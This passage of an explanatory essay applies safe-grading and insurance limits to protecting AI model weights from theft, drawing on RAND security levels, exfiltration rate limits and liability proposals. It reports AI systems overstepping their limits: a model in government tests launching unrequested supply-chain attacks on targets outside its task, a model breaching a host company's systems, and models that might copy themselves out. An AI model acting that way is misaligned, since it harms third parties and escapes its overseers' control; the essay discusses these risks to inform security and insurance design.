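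An owner would want to insure against lost profit and the cost of responding to the theft. It would insure against harm to others only if a court could make it pay for that harm, and only up to the amount it could afford to lose. A regulator cares most about harm to others, which is probably the largest of the three losses.

£35,000 in banknotes is worth about the same to the shopkeeper, the burglar and the insurer, so a single limit can protect the insurer and discourage the burglar. Model weights can be worth different amounts to their owner and to a thief, so a limit for them has to state whose valuation it uses.

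### The resistance formula without noise

The British rate for cash in a grade III safe is about £292 for each RU of complete access. At that rate, £1 billion worth of weights would need about 3.4 million RU, some 760 times the score of a grade XIII strongroom. The German limit for a grade XIII strongroom with an alarm is €10 million, which allows much more value for each RU, but the weights would still need about 115 times the strongroom's score.

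The figure is less absurd when converted into working time. With the highest tool coefficient, 35, it represents about 68 days of continuous work. A burglar could not run a concrete cutter in a bank for that long, but RAND notes that most advanced intruders who settle in a computer network remain there for years before anyone discovers them.

The difficulty lies in the coefficient for the risk of detection, because copying a file can be almost silent. Suppose an intruder works for 30 days, or 43,200 minutes, and the basic values for tools and knowledge come to 300 RU:

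| Coefficient | RU for time | Basic values | Resistance value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (the quietest tools for safes) | 216,000 | 300 | 216,300 |
| 0.001 (almost silent) | 43.2 | 300 | 344 |
| 0 (silent) | 0 | 300 | 300 |

In the second row, a month of work adds less to the score than a grade I safe needs for complete access, and nearly all of the score comes from the basic values. A scale of basic values alone is close to the attack-potential points for smartcards. It is also close to RAND's levels, because RAND classifies attackers by their skill, money and equipment.

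The time a theft takes matters again if the owner makes copying slow. RAND includes hardware limits on the rate of output at SL4, and Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave. RAND puts the size of leading models in the terabytes. A two-terabyte model takes about 27 minutes to copy at 10 gigabits per second, but about four months at 1.5 megabits per second. By then, on Epoch AI's estimate, open models would have caught up with the version being stolen.

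A slow connection also makes monitoring more useful. German insurers double the limit for a safe with an approved alarm because they assume someone will arrive in time. Security staff may well miss a theft that takes 27 minutes, but if it takes four months, they have many chances to notice it and cut the connection before the copy is complete.

The drawback is that the model can send out only about 30,000 words a second from each enclave. That may be enough for a research group but is probably far too little for a service with millions of users. A developer could put copies for customers in other stores, but those copies would lack the protection.

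Slow connections also do not stop distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the answers of an existing one. A September 2026 post listed on OpenAI's *Security* page is about the disruption of a coordinated distillation campaign. The campaign had presumably already extracted some of the model's value through the answers the model was meant to give.

### A trial table of limits

If only basic values remain, an insurer could try to derive a limit from the attacker's budget. The burglar's calculation for safes applies here too, except that a thief working from abroad may ignore the risk of arrest. A store at SL3 should stop operations that cost up to $1 million, so a thief has to spend more than that.

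The strict limits below assume that a thief who spends more always succeeds and gains the full value of the weights. The looser limits assume that the thief succeeds half the time and gains a tenth of the value. RAND does not propose either set of limits.

| Level | Strict limit | Looser limit |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | $1,000 | $20,000 |
| SL2 | $10,000 | $200,000 |
| SL3 | $1 million | $20 million |
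| SL4 | $10 million | $200 million |
| SL5 | $1 billion | $20 billion |

Valued at its training cost, GPT-4 would need SL5 under the strict limits and SL4 under the looser ones. Google recommends SL4 only for models that can fully automate AI research. For most models with high training costs, it therefore recommends a lower level than even the looser limits would require. Google's levels are based on the harm a stolen model could do, while the table's limits are based on the thief's profit, so an insurer could not simply adopt a developer's framework as its list of limits.

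The table applies best to criminals, who have to make a profit. A state may want a model for military or political reasons and accept a financial loss. RAND also warns against judging security by the cost of an attack when the attacker is a state, because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for. The top cyber powers can carry out more than 100 operations of the SL4 class in a year. If ten of those operations targeted the same store, each with a 1% chance of success, the chance of a theft would be nearly 10%.

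### How AI changes the cost of an attack

AI systems that can hack reduce the part of the basic value that stands for knowledge, because an attacker no longer has to find and pay experts. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the Astra model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at its Critical level for cybersecurity.

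RAND uses $500,000 as an example estimate of the cost of buying or developing one way to take over the Chrome browser. That is fifty times the total budget of an SL2 attacker. If an AI system could find a similar flaw for $5,000 worth of computing, the attacker could afford it. An SL2 store would then no longer stop the attackers it is meant to stop, even though its defences had not changed.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an early version of Astra on simulated tasks with OpenAI's safeguards against hacking switched off. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that the model completed an attack through a software supplier in 29.2% of runs, although nobody had asked for one and the targets lay outside its task. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs.

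The result does not show how often such an attack would succeed against a developer's weight store, because a simulation has no security staff who might notice it and OpenAI's public version refuses advanced hacking requests. The increase from one model to the next is more informative for an insurer. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) gives a doubling time of 4.2 months for the length of task that AI systems complete in four out of five attempts, which would be about a sevenfold increase over a year.

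A certificate for a weight store would have to either expire much sooner than the four years allowed for a safe or state which AI system the test team used, much as the T2 mark identifies the newer list of tools.

Owners can use the same AI systems to find and repair flaws first, which would raise the cost of an attack again. Google relies on automated defences when it recommends only level 2+ for models that help with cyberattacks. Whether owners or attackers gain more will probably vary by owner, because attackers can still exploit a flaw that the owner knows about but has not yet repaired.

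A weight store also has a risk that no safe has, because the model inside may help to open it. Axios reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains its leading models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of the training system. This isolation should also hinder outside thieves. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that tries to copy itself out as an insider threat.

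### Twenty copies

An owner who spreads cash among several safes reduces the most that one burglar can take. Copying weights to several sites increases the risk of losing everything to one thief, because each site holds a full copy. If a company has 20 sites, each with an independent 1% risk of a successful theft in a year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 18%.

| | Cash split equally among 20 sites | Weights copied to 20 sites |
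|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one theft | 18% | 18% |
| Loss from the first theft | One-twentieth of the total | The whole secret |
| Expected yearly loss | 1% of the total | 18% of the value |

To bring the risk to the weights back down to 1%, the company would have to cut the risk at each site to about 0.05%, or one theft in 2,000 years. Each site would need to be about twenty times as secure as a single store with the same overall risk.

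The assumption of independence makes a large difference. If all 20 sites shared a flaw and were always breached together, the chance of losing the weights would be only 1%, and the extra copies would be worth nothing to a thief who already had one. The cash owner would still have an expected loss of 1%, but could lose everything in one year.

A value limit for weights would therefore have to apply to the model, not to each site in the way that cash limits apply to each safe. It would have to take account of every store that holds a usable copy, because the weakest store largely determines the risk. RAND lists targeting less secure copies among the ways to steal weights, and treats keeping all copies on a few monitored systems as essential from SL2 onwards.

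### The case for a limit

Some legal scholars and policy researchers want AI developers to carry insurance. The insurance they propose covers harm to others, not stolen property. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, follows the example of nuclear power and argues that developers should be strictly liable for catastrophes up to a fixed sum and have to insure against that liability. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, also supports compulsory insurance, with more cover for more dangerous models. Neither proposes graded stores for model weights, but an insurer that had to pay for the misuse of a stolen model would have a reason to want them.

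Both start from the problem that a company cannot pay more than it owns. A developer that could cause $100 billion of harm but has only $10 billion has no financial incentive to prevent the other $90 billion. Insurance only partly solves this, because policies also have limits, but an insurer has to consider the risk before a loss occurs.

Insurers could also create a market for tests. Manufacturers pay laboratories to attack their safes because customers get more cover for a graded safe. No developer gets a comparable benefit for proving that its weight store meets SL3. According to a RAND study of how the nuclear, chemical and health care industries enforce security standards, verification and enforcement are two of the four elements that such a system needs. A tested grade would provide verification, and the threat of losing cover could provide some enforcement.

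Developers mostly assess themselves. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current version, criticises Google for relying on its own judgement with limited outside accountability. Anthropic includes external review in its policy, and thinks its recommendations would probably work best if third parties decided whether a developer's case for safety was good enough. An insurer would be a third party that, unlike an invited reviewer, has its own money at stake.

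A value limit would also require stronger protection when more is at stake. Google and Anthropic already accept that more capable models need stronger protection. A value limit would extend that principle to the number of copies and to expensive models that have not crossed any capability threshold.

How well this would work depends on whether developers care about the cover. Extra cover can persuade a shopkeeper to buy a better safe, but a developer that spends billions on computing might not mind losing even a policy as large as Blue Vault's $150 million. Compulsory insurance would give insurers more influence, which is one reason Trout and Weil want it. In cyber insurance, strict insurers lost customers to lenient ones, which suggests that voluntary cover would do little.

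### The case against, and some replies

Insurers have almost no past losses on which to base a price. In 2024 RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which someone had leaked one of the most capable models of its time. If a dozen developers each had a 1% risk of theft a year, insurers would see about one theft every eight years, assuming all thefts were detected.

Supporters can answer that British cash ratings also seem to rest on custom, and that insurers covered nuclear plants before they had a record of accidents. The comparison with cash ratings is limited because thousands of shops make enough claims for insurers to notice when a limit is much too high, while a dozen weight stores might make none for decades. An insurer could start with low limits and raise them as test results accumulate, but it would be relying on the tests much more than insurers do with safes.

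State thieves are a more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues treat top-priority state operations as the main threat, and cyber insurers already exclude some state-backed attacks. A policy could cover theft by criminals and insiders and leave theft by states to the government. That would still reward better protection up to SL3, but it would cover only the smaller risk. The owner might also not learn for years whether the thief was a state, so the owner and insurer could disagree about whether the policy applied. Compulsory cover without a state exclusion would avoid this dispute, if any insurer would sell it.

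An insurer also pays only for thefts that someone discovers. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks by top state actors they knew of had never become public. If a thief copies weights without leaving a trace, the insurer keeps the premium and has no financial reason to look harder for such thefts.

The laboratory could partly address this by placing a dummy file the size of the weights in the store, letting its team try to copy it out, and recording how much they had copied before the owner's staff noticed. This would measure the risk of detection directly, whereas the tool coefficient for safes is only based on an assumption about it. The result would be a poor guide to an attack by a state with methods the laboratory lacks, and the staff might be more alert if they knew a test was under way.

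The harm could also exceed what any policy would cover. A pandemic costs thousands of times the $3 billion that underwriters could offer for traditional valuables. Trout would cap the developer's liability, which makes the risk insurable but leaves the public to bear any losses above the cap. Weil would have courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer had also risked an uninsurable disaster. That could work for accidents with a model in use, but it suits theft less well because the first misuse of a stolen model might be the disaster.

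A regulator could set a limit without an insured sum by forbidding developers to keep models with certain capabilities in storage that tests below a certain grade. This would avoid having to price the harm. It would resemble what Google and Anthropic already recommend, but with a compulsory test in place of the developer's own assessment. But it would remove the insurer, the only party that loses money when a grade is too high.

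Finally, a developer cannot meet the limit by removing part of a model from the store, as a shopkeeper can by banking surplus cash, because the model would no longer run there. It can instead delete copies, slow the connections, move the model to a better store, or put only smaller, less capable models at its weaker sites. For a developer that serves customers from many data centres, each of these choices raises costs or slows the service, so it would have to decide which models are worth running at all 20 sites and which should stay at one.
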